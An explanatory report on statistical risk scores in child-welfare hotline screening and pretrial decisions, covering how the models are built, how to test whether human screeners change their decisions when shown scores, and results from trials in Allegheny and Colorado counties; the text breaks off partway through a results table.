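# Risk scores and human reviewers: whether decisions change, and who sees the score

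## What a risk score tells a screener, and what the screener decides

A risk score is a number, computed from records, that ranks people by the estimated chance of a specific future event. Public agencies in several fields now show these scores to officials, who keep the legal power to decide and usually have information that no database holds. A child-abuse hotline worker sees a score before deciding whether to send someone to a family's home, and a judge sees one before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The results depend on who sees the score, when and in what form they see it, and what an official must do to disagree with it.

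Child protection has the richest evidence on these choices. Agencies in the United States respond to about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial of a risk score in one Colorado county. They cannot visit every family, and staff often have only minutes to decide which ones to visit. A child may suffer further abuse or die if staff pass over a family that needed a visit, but visiting a family without cause puts it through an intrusive inquiry.

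### From the call to the courtroom

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score at its child welfare hotline since August 2016. The county Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the system as the first of its kind in child welfare.

A report begins when a teacher, police officer, neighbour or relative contacts the state or county hotline. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) explains how the law then divides these reports. Reports of abuse or severe neglect, 17 percent of the total in 2015, must go to investigation within 24 hours. The county has discretion only over the remaining reports, which fall under "general protective services".

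The screener, which can mean one official or a team, makes that choice. In Allegheny the call screener checks the account with the caller, adds other members of the household, and looks up their names in a county data warehouse that combines child-protection records with those of mental health, drug treatment and homelessness services. The screener then runs the tool. The screener and a supervisor, who now have the caller's account, the family's records and the tool's result, either screen the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. Sometimes they order a short field visit first. From April 2010 to May 2016, before the county introduced the tool, it screened out 52 percent of its general reports.

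In Colorado counties, groups decide which reports to screen in. In the trial county, a hotline worker writes down the allegation, and a team of about five social workers, with at least one supervisor, reviews it the next weekday morning. One member reads the allegation aloud, others look up the family's history, and someone, usually the supervisor, opens the score. The team discusses the report until it agrees. It screens in about 30 percent of reports. When it screens a report out, the family often never learns that anyone reported them.

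In Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, similar teams handle roughly 85 percent of reports. The state's computers match new reports to old records only overnight, so the score arrives a day after the call (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*). Staff therefore respond to emergencies without it.

After a screen-in, an investigator visits the home and speaks with the alleged victims, the alleged perpetrators and the person who made the report. The investigator decides whether the evidence supports the allegation and may recommend voluntary services, mandatory services or, in extreme cases, foster care. A court becomes involved only if the agency asks a judge to order a child's removal. The trial county removed two percent of the children in the study. All three counties withhold the score from investigators so that it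 does not influence their judgement, a practice called blinding.

### How the scores are built

A research group led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan at Auckland University of Technology developed the Allegheny tool and both Colorado tools, using much the same method for each. The Douglas County report describes the method in the most detail.

The developers started from old cases whose outcomes they already knew. They assembled 221,519 rows of data from the Denver area and Larimer County, with one row for each child on each report between January 2015 and September 2016. Each row has 460 items. Of these, 218 concern public benefits, 155 concern earlier contact with child protection or juvenile justice, 51 concern age and gender, 26 record how many people the current report names and in what roles, and 10 concern active cases. The developers also tried 41 items related to race but left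 them out of the final model.

They then fitted a logistic regression. This method gives each item a weight, adds up the weighted items, and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

chance of removal = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₆₀x₄₆₀))

Here each x is an item from the child's row and each w is its weight. The developers chose a version called the lasso, which also caps the combined size of the weights. The cap pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the finished formula uses fewer items. They fitted the weights on about 70 percent of the rows and checked the predictions on the rest. A more elaborate method, XGBoost, predicted somewhat better in that check, but they kept the lasso because it was easier to run and interpret.

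The trial county's model was built from about 500,000 past child-reports and several hundred items. For the first Allegheny version, the developers analysed nearly 77,000 reports and 800 items, according to the April 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The number of items in a category is a poor guide to that category's influence. In the trial county's model, most of the predictive power comes from the family's past involvement with child protection, and 29 percent of the children in the trial had no such history.

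All these models predict removal from the home within two years. Allegheny's first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that target because a high score could reflect events other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a firmer sign of danger, but it is still a proxy for harm, because officials and judges decide on removals and the model partly reproduces their past habits. On its public page, the county says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years. The 2024 review describes the outcome more precisely, as a judge's order for removal.

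The developers know the target is a proxy, and they have checked it against other records. In Douglas County, they compared scores with later severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents. Grimon and Mills used hospital records that the developers never had, and found that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds doctors associate with maltreatment. This is good evidence that the score tracks danger as well as the agency's habits.

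Such checks leave two problems unsolved. One is selective labels: some outcomes appear only in cases that received a particular decision. A removal usually follows an investigation, so we cannot learn from a screened-out child's file what an investigator would have found. In Allegheny's older data, 13 percent of screened-in children entered placement within two years, against 5 percent of those screened out. That gap presumably arises partly because screeners chose well and partly because investigations can lead to removal.

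The other problem, which Grimon and Mills stress, is that the level of risk differs from the benefit of acting on it. If a caseworker already visits a family every week, the children may have a high score but gain nothing from another investigation. A screener has to judge what an investigation would change, which the model was never trained to estimate.

### How to read a score from 1 to 20

Screeners do not usually work with the probability itself. The developers sort the children in the historical data by predicted risk and cut the list into twenty equal groups, so that a 1 marks the lowest-risk twentieth and a 20 the highest. The score is therefore a rank, and the distance between ranks varies enormously. In the trial county the predicted chance of removal was:

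| Score | Chance of removal within two years |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.5 percent |
| 15 | 14 percent |
| 20 | 48 percent |

The fourteen steps from 1 to 15 add about 14 percentage points to the estimated chance that a child will be removed from home, and the five steps from 15 to 20 add 34. A score of 10 means at most a 14 percent chance, though a newcomer might assume it means half the risk of a 20. Even at 20, the model estimates that slightly more than half of the children will stay at home. The trial county's screen showed the probability in a corner, and workers knew that the scale was uneven, but they appear to have used only the 1-to-20 number in their discussions.

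A score also depends on the population used to set its cut-offs. Douglas County's cut-offs come from the whole Denver area, where families have higher risk on average, so many of the county's scores are low. A household's score is that of its highest-scoring child, whether or not the caller was worried about that child.

Developers usually sum up a model's accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The trial county's model has an AUC of 0.76. This means that if we randomly picked one child whom the county later removed and one whom it did not, the model would give the removed child the higher risk in 76 of 100 such pairs. Guessing at random would get 50 right, and a perfect model would get all 100. Grimon and Mills call 0.76 good discrimination. It is respectable for an event this rare and this dependent on human decisions, but the model still puts about one pair in four in the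 wrong order. An AUC also doesn't show whether 14 in 100 children given a risk of "14 percent" are in fact removed, or at what score an agency should act.

### What the screener knows and the score leaves out

The Colorado tools do not use the current allegation. In the trial county, the text of a new report never reaches the state servers that run the model, so the developers could not have included it. Douglas County's model does use the 26 items on who appears in the report, including whether the child is an alleged victim, but trainers told staff that scores "would not reflect anything about the current allegations".

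This gap is the main reason to keep a person in the decision. The content of the call is private information: facts that the reviewer has and the score does not use. Training in the trial county included two examples of why this information matters. In the first, a child with no history may have a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse. In the second, a child has a long history and a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new complaint does not amount to abuse or neglect under state law.

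The score gives a screener few new facts. Workers in the trial county could look up nearly all of its inputs themselves. But it weighs hundreds of entries the same way every time, which people in a hurry do not do. Before Allegheny had its tool, a father's criminal record might influence one decision and go unnoticed in the next.

It is harder to establish whether Allegheny's current version has the same gap as Colorado's. The county's public page mentions integrated data from the warehouse but does not say whether the allegation counts. The 2024 review gives past referrals as an example of an input, but it also says that screeners run the tool once the file is complete, including the allegations. The list of inputs is the first thing to request when judging such a system, because without it nobody can tell what information the screener has that the model lacks, or whether a screener who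 reacts to a grave allegation is counting it twice.

Courts use similar scores. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. A pretrial score uses mainly the defendant's criminal record to estimate the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge also has private information from the hearing, such as the circumstances of the alleged offence or a relative's offer of a place to stay. The problem of selective labels is more severe here than at a hotline, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. The consequences are also more immediate, because a judge can jail someone that day, whereas a screener's decision opens an inquiry.

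### Where hotlines use scores in 2026

Allegheny County still uses its tool. As of April 2024, the county's review listed similar systems in Los Angeles County and in Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado, and it identified Larimer as the site of Grimon and Mills's trial. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, from August 2026, reports that only a handful of agencies have adopted the technology. Some states have held back over concerns about bias.

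Federal money may change this. On May 28, 2026, the Administration for Children and Families, the part of the US health department that funds child welfare, announced $6 million for pilots meant to scale county-level tools to whole states. The formal notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offers ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects. It lists hotline intake first among its favoured uses and requires each project to explain how it will set risk thresholds, "including opportunities for clinical overrides".

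The awards went to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, and are expected to start on September 30, 2026. Only some of the ten will score hotline calls. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, for instance, mentions decisions about intervention, placement, reunification and services. For now the grants are plans for new tools and don't add to the count of working hotline scores.

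### Score, recommendation, default

The head of the federal agency told StateScoop that the funded projects offer "decision support, not decision making". That phrase covers several different arrangements. An agency can show only the score, as the Colorado counties do. It can attach a recommendation, an action such as "investigate" that is tied to a score or a range of scores, and leave the screener to decide whether to follow it. Or it can set a default, an action that takes effect unless an official changes it, as Allegheny does at both ends of its scale.

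An override is a decision that goes against a recommendation or a default. A Colorado team that closes a report with a score of 19 has not overridden anything, because the county never said what teams should do with that score.

Giving screeners a risk score can have four outcomes, and one office may see all of them. Screeners may ignore the score, in which case the agency has paid for a tool that doesn't change its decisions. They may simply obey it, so that their decisions no longer reflect the content of the call, which they were there to contribute. Researchers call it automation bias when someone follows a computed output despite other available evidence that it is wrong. Screeners may use the score well, relying on it for the family's history and departing from it when the allegation gives them reason to. If screener and score together do better than either would alone, the result is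 called complementarity. Or screeners may use the score badly, departing from it on the cases it ranks correctly and following it on the others, and the agency may make worse decisions than its staff made before.

These four can look alike from outside. The figure agencies can most easily get is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the recommendation, whatever caused the match. But decisions can match a recommendation that nobody has seen, as they did in Douglas County. Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated scores for reports from 2016 and early 2017, which teams had decided without any score. The teams had screened in 46 percent of the children with a score of 1 and screened out over 40 percent of those with a score of 20. The developers took this as a sign of poor triage, and some of it probably was, although a child with a score of 1 should still be investigated if the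 allegation is grave. The same figures also show that the teams had already closed 54 percent of the lowest-scoring cases and investigated more than half of the highest-scoring ones. A rule of "close the 1s, investigate the 20s" would therefore have had an agreement rate above one half before anyone had seen a score. To learn what the score changes, an agency needs to measure the effect of access, which is the difference in decisions or outcomes between cases where officials could see the score and similar cases where they could not.

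## How to test whether a score changes decisions

Take an invented county where screeners can see the scores. They receive 200 reports with high scores and investigate 160 of them. If the county recommends investigating every high-score report, its agreement rate is 80 percent, and a manager could easily take that as proof that staff rely on the tool. Now suppose the same screeners handle 200 similar reports with the scores hidden, and investigate 150. The effect of access is then:

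160/200 − 150/200 = 80% − 75% = 5 percentage points

The rest of the agreement comes from facts that would have led to an investigation anyway, such as an alarming call or a long family record that the screener looked up by hand.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The Associated Press reported that a Carnegie Mellon University team found Allegheny's social workers disagreed with the tool about one-third of the time in its first years. The workers were therefore not simply obeying it, but the figure doesn't show how many of the other two-thirds of decisions the tool influenced.

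The five-point effect is also a net figure, so it can understate how many decisions changed. Access to the score led to 10 more investigations on balance, but it may have prompted 20 that the screeners would not otherwise have ordered and stopped 10 that they would have, for a total of 30 changed decisions. The totals are compatible with anything from 10 changes to 90, since the screeners could have investigated all 50 reports they would otherwise have closed and closed 40 they would otherwise have investigated. A county has reason to want the full count because each dropped investigation could spare a family or leave a child in danger.

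To measure how often the score changes a decision, the agency needs screeners to record one decision before they see the score and another afterwards. People also change their minds on a second look, so for some reports screeners need to make the second decision without a score, for comparison. An agency that can't do this can at least break its results down by score. The breakdown will show whether access raises investigations among reports scored 20 and lowers them among reports scored 1, though opposite changes at the same score will still cancel out.

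### Randomising access by household

The most reliable way to learn what screeners would have done without the score is to choose at random which households' scores they see. In the Colorado trial, software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time a report named it. A worker then looked up every report in the tool, which showed scores for only one group. For the other group, the team carried on as usual. Because the groups differed only by chance, any difference in later decisions or outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from access to the scores.

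Grimon and Mills randomized households because one screening decision covers every child in a home and because families are often reported again. Children in the trial had 2.2 reports on average. If the software had randomized each report separately, a family with three reports would have had a 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5 percent chance of at least one discussion with the score, and its later outcomes would then not have belonged to either group. A separate trial in Douglas County randomized by team and day. That design can test whether access to the score changes the immediate decision, but it makes it harder to compare what happens to families over the following years.

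Households also split and merge, so the software tracked mothers. Even so, the score became available for 80 children in the no-score group after the makeup of their families changed. Grimon and Mills checked the random assignment by comparing the groups on facts that predated it, such as earlier hospital visits, and found no more difference than chance would produce.

A trial like this measures the overall effect of showing a score, but it can't identify which part of showing it caused that effect. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists file their plans before they have results, listed four groups: no tool, score only, explanation only, and score with explanation. The county could not manage that many, and the trial went ahead with two. Grimon and Mills concede that any number on the screen might have helped by reminding workers to think about the family's history.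 A trial also can't measure how well the model would do alone unless the model alone decides some cases, which state law ruled out here.

### Comparing sessions before and after launch

Sometimes an agency has already launched, or refuses to draw lots, but part of the office has to work without the score. Researchers can then compare the change in that part with the change in the rest. Suppose that only morning teams get the score, and that teams investigate these percentages of reports (the numbers are invented):

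| | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning teams (score after launch) | 45 | 43 | −2 |
| Afternoon teams (never a score) | 40 | 41 | +1 |

The estimated effect is −2 − (+1) = −3 points. This method, difference in differences, removes any lasting gap between mornings and afternoons and any change that affects both equally. It works only if the two would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If schools start phoning in the evening in the same month as the launch, mornings will change for a reason unrelated to the score. Several months of data from before the launch help show whether mornings and afternoons used to move together.

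*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States where, after the tool launched in December 2021, a technical constraint allowed morning teams but not afternoon teams to display the score. Morning teams screened in 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both sessions. The score may not explain this 11-percentage-point gap, because the sessions received different mixes of callers and allegations, and the gap may have existed before the launch.

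Only data from before the launch could settle that, and here the study has a serious weakness. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a difference-in-differences model, but they acknowledge among the limitations that they could not use such an estimator, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period. Their results therefore depend on statistical adjustment for the supervisor, the date and the type of report, and deserve less weight than the method's name suggests.

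### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Many tools attach a colour, a label or a default to a range of scores. Reports just below and just above a boundary have nearly the same estimated risk, but only those above it get the label. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot the investigation rate against the estimated risk, fit a separate line to the reports on each side of the boundary, and measure the gap between the lines at the boundary. If nothing else changes at the boundary and nobody can move a report across it, the label probably caused the gap.

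Screeners see a score on both sides of the line, so the gap measures only what the label adds to the number, and only for cases near the line. A jump where the screen turns red does not show how screeners treat a score of 5. Often several things change at the line at once. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how Allegheny's tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" once any child's removal score reached 18. At or above that score, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. A comparison at 18 would measure the combined effect of the label and the approval rule.

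Haim and Vaithianathan tried this method at the four boundaries where their county's screen changed colour. Investigation rates rose at the boundary from orange to red and unexpectedly fell at the lowest boundary. I would not rely on either result. The boundaries were at 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.73 on the model's scale, and each comparison used cases up to 0.10 away on either side, so a report at 0.48 counted as both just above one boundary and just below the next. Narrower windows would have made the two sides more alike, but they held too few cases. The study also tested two kinds of decision across the four boundaries, so one or two odd results could be due to chance.

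### Wrongly computed scores

Software faults sometimes show screeners a wrong score, which no agency would do deliberately. Researchers can later recalculate the correct score for each report and compare it with the one displayed. For example, a fault might display 14 for some of the reports whose correct score was 19. If screeners investigated a larger share of the reports that displayed 19, the displayed number influenced them.

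The reverse comparison tests whether screeners notice danger that the displayed score doesn't reflect. Among reports that all displayed 14, some should have shown 14 and others 19. If screeners investigated a larger share of those that should have shown 19, they had picked up the additional danger from the call or from their own search of the records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues used a fault in Allegheny's tool to test whether the score changed decisions. The method works only if the fault is unrelated to anything else that affects the decision. But a database query that wrongly returns zero, as some did in Allegheny, can distort only the scores of families with entries in that database. Recalculating scores later is also flawed, because files change. If the agency has since named a different person as the perpetrator, the new score uses a fact nobody had when the decision was made.

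### Recording what teams say

All these methods compare decisions but not the reasoning behind them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning directly. Douglas County randomly gave some teams access to the score and filmed 52 meetings. Of these, 41 produced usable recordings, which covered 207 reports. Research assistants transcribed and timed the discussions, and the researchers sorted the remarks into themes twice, independently, then resolved their disagreements.

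A transcript can capture a team reversing itself after someone reads out the score, or explaining why a score of 18 doesn't matter this time. It can also reveal some of the changes in opposite directions that cancel out in a net figure. But people don't voice every reason, and a team on camera may behave better than usual. Filming also began soon after the tool arrived, when staff were still getting used to it. Transcripts covering 207 reports are useful for learning how a score enters a discussion, but they give a poor estimate of how often it alters the result.

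A cheaper test is to compare written notes from discussions held with and without the score. Grimon and Mills trained a text model on notes from about 11,000 reports to see whether the topics discussed could predict if the team had access to the score. The AUC was about 0.55, where 0.50 is guessing. Discussions with the score differed so slightly that anyone reading a handful of notes would probably miss the difference.

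### Offered against consulted

Giving a team access to a score doesn't mean that the team opens it. Workers in the Colorado trial wrote down the score in 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. Suppose access raised investigations by an average of 2 points (an invented figure). If the score had no effect where nobody opened it, the whole change came from the 73 percent:

effect where consulted = effect of access ÷ share consulted = 2 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 2.7 points

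The condition can fail because workers who know that a score exists might search the records more carefully in case a supervisor checks the score later. The share can also be wrong. Grimon and Mills regard 73 percent as a minimum, since some teams probably looked at the score and forgot to note that they had. If the true share were 90 percent, the effect where teams consulted the score would be only 2.2 points.

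Without the division, comparing cases where staff opened the score with cases where they didn't can mislead, because staff choose when to look and may look more often when a case worries them. Haim and Vaithianathan's results also changed direction depending on the comparison group. In one comparison, which covers over 40,000 records, children whose teams used the tool were 3 percentage points less likely to return to the hotline within two years. In another, which covers about 12,000 records from after the launch, they were 5 percentage points more likely to return (56 percent against 51).

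A county deciding whether to launch a voluntary tool needs to know the effect of giving staff access to the score, because staff will skip it in practice too. The larger figure matters more to a county considering whether to make consultation compulsory, but it describes only the cases in which staff already choose to look at the score.

For 11 percent of the children in the Colorado trial's access group, workers tried to open the score but the system failed to provide it. Those children later fared about the same as the no-score group, which suggests that the score itself mattered, rather than the act of looking for it. This evidence is weak because a comparison with so few children would probably have missed a real difference.

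### When the same staff handle both groups

In the trial, the same workers discussed families with and without visible scores, often on the same morning. This can bias the measured effect in either direction. Workers may learn from the scores which histories are dangerous and apply that knowledge to families whose scores they can't see. Decisions then improve for both groups, and the measured effect is too small. Or workers may focus on the families with visible scores and rush the others, which makes the measured effect too large.

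Grimon and Mills looked for the second problem by comparing days when many families had scores with days when few did. Families without scores did no worse on days with many scores, and teams spent about as long on them. To look for learning, the researchers split the trial into four periods and found similar benefits in the first three. Both results are reassuring, but the margins of error are wide. An agency could avoid the problem by giving some offices access to the score and withholding it from others. However, it would then be comparing perhaps a dozen offices instead of thousands of households, and other differences between the offices would be hard to separate from the effect of the score.

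Effects can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effect they measured shrank after the early months, even as staff consulted the score more often. Perhaps staff had already learned what they could from the tool, or perhaps they opened it out of habit and ignored it. Short follow-up can also make an effect appear to fade. The Colorado benefit disappears for the last quarter of families, but those families had the least time to visit a hospital before the data ended. An agency that wants to know whether an effect lasts should follow every family for the same length of time and continue to withhold the score for a small share of households after the main trial ends.

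### How many cases a test needs

The invented county's 200 reports per group are far too few. With investigation rates of 75 and 80 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +13 points, so the county couldn't rule out that the score had no effect or reduced investigations. The usual formula for the number of reports needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

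Here p₁ and p₂ are the two investigation rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. For the invented county:

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,090 reports per group

These counts include only high-score reports, so the county would need many more reports overall. Detecting an increase of 2 percentage points, from 75 to 77 percent, would take about 7,100 reports per group. The Colorado trial had 2,832 reports across all scores, too few to detect a change that small in the investigation rate.

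Three siblings on one report share a single screening decision, so they count once in a comparison of decisions. Their later injuries are separate events, but children in the same home tend to have similar outcomes. Grimon and Mills assumed an average of two children per household and a correlation of 0.4 between siblings. If every household has two children, this multiplies the number of children needed by 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.4. Uneven household sizes raise the multiplier further.

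### Decisions, outcomes and gaps between groups

An agency has to test separately whether decisions changed, whether outcomes improved, and whether differences between groups changed. The number of investigations can stay the same while teams investigate more urgent cases in place of less urgent ones, as Grimon and Mills concluded had happened in the county they studied. The number can also rise without protecting more children, so a change in decisions doesn't show that anyone is better off. Outcomes can also improve on average while the gap widens between rich and poor families, or between Black and white families.

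To test whether seeing the score changes the gap in investigation rates between two groups of families, the analyst measures the gap when reviewers can see the score and subtracts the gap when they can't. This estimate is very imprecise when the groups are small. Only 170 of the 4,681 children in the Colorado trial were Black, and when Grimon and Mills divided them by whether reviewers could see the score and by high or low score, the smallest group had 23 children. Missing records make the problem worse, and Haim and Vaithianathan had no race recorded for 44 percent of their children. The analyst also needs data on children's outcomes, because a drop in investigations of Black families could mean fewer needless visits or more overlooked children.

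Measuring outcomes brings back the problem of selective labels, because investigators see only the homes they visit. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 reported children, 100 have an injury. Without the score, teams investigate 300 of the children and find 40 of the injured ones. With the score, they investigate 300 from a similar group and find 60. The agency's records show a 50 percent rise in confirmed injuries, although just as many children were hurt and the teams were only better at choosing which homes to visit. Counts of removals can mislead in the same way. Blinding investigators to the score, as Allegheny County (2024) does, makes their findings more useful but doesn't reveal injuries in homes they don't visit.

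Hospitals record a child's injury whether or not the agency ever visited the family. Grimon and Mills obtained emergency and inpatient records for the whole state, so that families who moved to another county would stay in the data. They began counting 30 days after the draw, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit for a child's untreated condition.

Hospital records also have gaps, because families who fear the agency may avoid doctors, and fewer visits would look like an improvement. The researchers therefore checked that the total number of hospital visits had not fallen. They also looked at visits for cancer, which no screening decision should affect, but cancer was too rare for this check to detect much. They had registered their list of hospital measures before they received the records, which made it harder to pick flattering results, but they had not registered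 the formula that combines the measures into one index.

Outside records also let researchers study the children whom teams screened out. Because of the draw, both groups start with the same underlying danger. If teams close the same share of reports in each group, and the screened-out children in the access group later have fewer injuries, the teams with access must have chosen safer cases to close. The shares must be equal because a group that investigates more reports might close safer cases on average without any improvement in judgement.

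### What to log before launch

Many of these tests depend on records that nobody can recreate afterwards. The agency should start logging several months before launch, with the model running but its scores hidden, so that it has a baseline of decisions teams made without seeing the scores. Scoring old reports, as Vaithianathan and colleagues did for Douglas County, is a fair substitute only if the database still shows the data it held on the day of each call.

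| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Time of the report and of the discussion, the session, and who took part | Separates sessions with and without access, and shows which staff handled both groups |
| The 1-to-20 score and the exact probability for every report, including hidden scores | Allows comparison at each level of risk and close to a threshold |
| The model version and the value of every input at that moment | Exposes wrongly computed scores |
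| The household's assigned group, and whether the screen actually displayed a score | Keeps the draw intact and identifies system failures |
| When a worker opened the score, captured by the software | Gives the share consulted without relying on handwritten notes |
| A provisional decision before the score appears, at least for a sample of reports | Reveals changes in both directions |
| The final decision, its time and the stated reason | Provides the result to compare |
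| Identifiers that link siblings, mothers and later reports | Keeps families in one group and allows follow-up |
| Race, ethnicity and income, with a note of who supplied them | Makes it possible to measure gaps between groups |

The agency should also sign its data agreements with hospitals before launch. Grimon and Mills had planned to use school records as well but never gained access to them.

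## What happened when child-protection screeners were given scores

In the three western counties with detailed results, giving screening teams a score changed the number of investigations little or not at all. Yet in one of them, the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, children whose teams could see a score went on to have fewer of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment. If that result is real, the teams must have chosen different families to investigate without investigating more of them. This explanation needs checking, because teams filmed elsewhere in Colorado hardly ever changed their minds after seeing a score.

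### Two reversals in Douglas County

Douglas County chose by lottery which teams would see scores. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three researchers, say that teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills, citing a 2022 draft, say that discussions also became slightly shorter.

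The trial could not show whether children were safer afterwards, because Covid disrupted it and many families first discussed without a score were later discussed again by a team that had one.

Eiermann and colleagues suspect that teams investigated more high-risk reports because they feared closing a case in which a child was later hurt. If so, a score will tend to add visits for high-risk reports without removing any for low-risk ones. An agency that buys a tool to spare families needless visits may not get that result.

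In the filmed meetings, the score usually contributed little. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report, including 3 on the family's history, 4.5 on the new allegation and just under 3 on initial deliberation. The county told them to form a view before opening the score, so a change of mind should appear in the transcript. Eiermann and colleagues found two such changes in the 207 reports.

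In one case, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one member argued for another look at the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though nobody was certain. In the other case, a team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. The score was 20, and a worker, no longer comfortable with the decision, messaged the colleagues handling the open case and proposed merging the two.

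The figure of two in 207 understates how often a score changed a decision, because many of the 207 reports went to teams without access to the scores. Eiermann and colleagues write that "a subset" went to teams with access, but don't give a count. Some reports that arrived after 5 pm also had no score.

Their statistics allow a rough estimate. They tested whether teams investigated higher-scoring reports more often and found a slope of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.04. A standard error shrinks as the number of reports, n, grows:

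n ≈ 1 ÷ (0.04² × p(1 − p) × s²)

Here p is the share of reports that teams investigated, and s is the standard deviation of the scores. If teams investigated half the reports and the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 20 (s ≈ 5.8), n, the number of reports, is about 75. If the scores were closer together (s = 5), n is 100. Both figures assume that the test covered only reports whose scores the teams saw. Two reversals in 75 to 100 reports is a rate of 2 to 3 percent, but with counts this small the true rate could be below 1 percent or as high as 9 percent.

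The teams couldn't act on most scores, because they had to choose between investigating and closing and couldn't translate a number from the middle of the scale into either. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Another team dismissed an 8 because it matched their own uncertainty. But in Douglas County every score below 9 meant a chance of removal under 5 percent, so the team had mistaken a low-risk score for a middling one.

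When a score agreed with the team's view, members said so and moved on, but they usually explained away scores that disagreed. Some of their objections were sound, as when they defended four decisions to close a report by pointing out that the family already had a social worker or that a parent had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. Others were mistaken. One worker expected a high score because of a parent's criminal record, which the Douglas model does not use. Some workers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials, and some did not know which records went into the score, so they couldn't judge when to distrust it.

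The flat slope is weak evidence that scores rarely led teams to reconsider, though Eiermann and colleagues treat it as confirmation. They had no slope for teams without scores to compare it with. If those teams investigated high-scoring reports less often than low-scoring ones, a flat slope among teams with scores would be a change. The count of reversals also misses any team that was undecided and used the score to decide.

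### Small and uncertain effects in a western county

Haim and Vaithianathan had far more data, about 129,000 child-reports from October 2020 to September 2023. Only 12,243 of these show whether a morning or an afternoon team handled the report, and all of them date from after the launch, so there is no baseline for comparing the two sessions.

They conclude that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports and had no effect on higher-risk ones. They also conclude that it moved some families from formal investigation to a lighter assessment, which requires no formal finding. Their tables support only part of this. The fullest model of access uses about 22,800 records and adjusts for the supervisor, the date and the type of report. Adding up its coefficients gives these changes in the investigation rate:

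| Risk band | Change with access to the score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 |
| Low | −4.0 |
| Medium | −2.2 |
| High | +4.8 |
| Very high | +1.6 |

The decreases at the bottom of the risk scale match the authors' account, although the one for very-low-risk reports could be due to chance. The increase for high-risk reports does not match it. The difference between the changes in the high and very low bands is statistically significant at the 1 percent level. It resembles the Douglas County result, where scores increased investigations at the top of the scale.

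The conclusion about lighter assessments is no better supported. In the same models, lighter assessments were 4.9 points less common among very-low-risk reports, and formal investigations were 1.2 points more common. Teams with access seem to have closed some reports that would otherwise have led to a lighter assessment. They did not move families from formal investigations to lighter assessments.

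The paper's account fits another comparison better, between reports where staff used the tool and reports where they did not. In the fullest version of that comparison, investigations fell by about 9 points in both the low and medium bands. But staff chose when to use the tool. The paper also contradicts itself here too. One passage attributes the overall fall in investigations to "increasing screening rates" for low-risk reports. The paper concludes that use of the tool went with fewer investigations, yet its summary table shows that teams investigated 46 percent of reports when they used it and 39 percent when they did not.

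Even the description of the model is doubtful, because it combines details of two different sets of records. The count of 221,519 training records is in the Douglas County report, but the years 2010 to 2014 are those Grimon and Mills give for their own county's larger set.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effect faded, but readers can't check this because none of their tables divides the results by month. The study therefore doesn't give an agency good reason to expect either a fading effect or a lasting one. It is better evidence that a score has only a small influence on a busy office when its use is voluntary.

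### Fewer hospital visits in the Colorado trial

Only Grimon and Mills combined random assignment with outside records of children's health. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and they followed its 4,681 children in hospital records until June 2022.

The main measure, the harm index, puts six kinds of hospital visit on a common scale and averages them. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to scores. The p-value was 0.046, meaning that if access had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5 times in 100. For comparison, children removed from home during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children, a difference about nine times as large.

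| Type of visit | Average per child without the score | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
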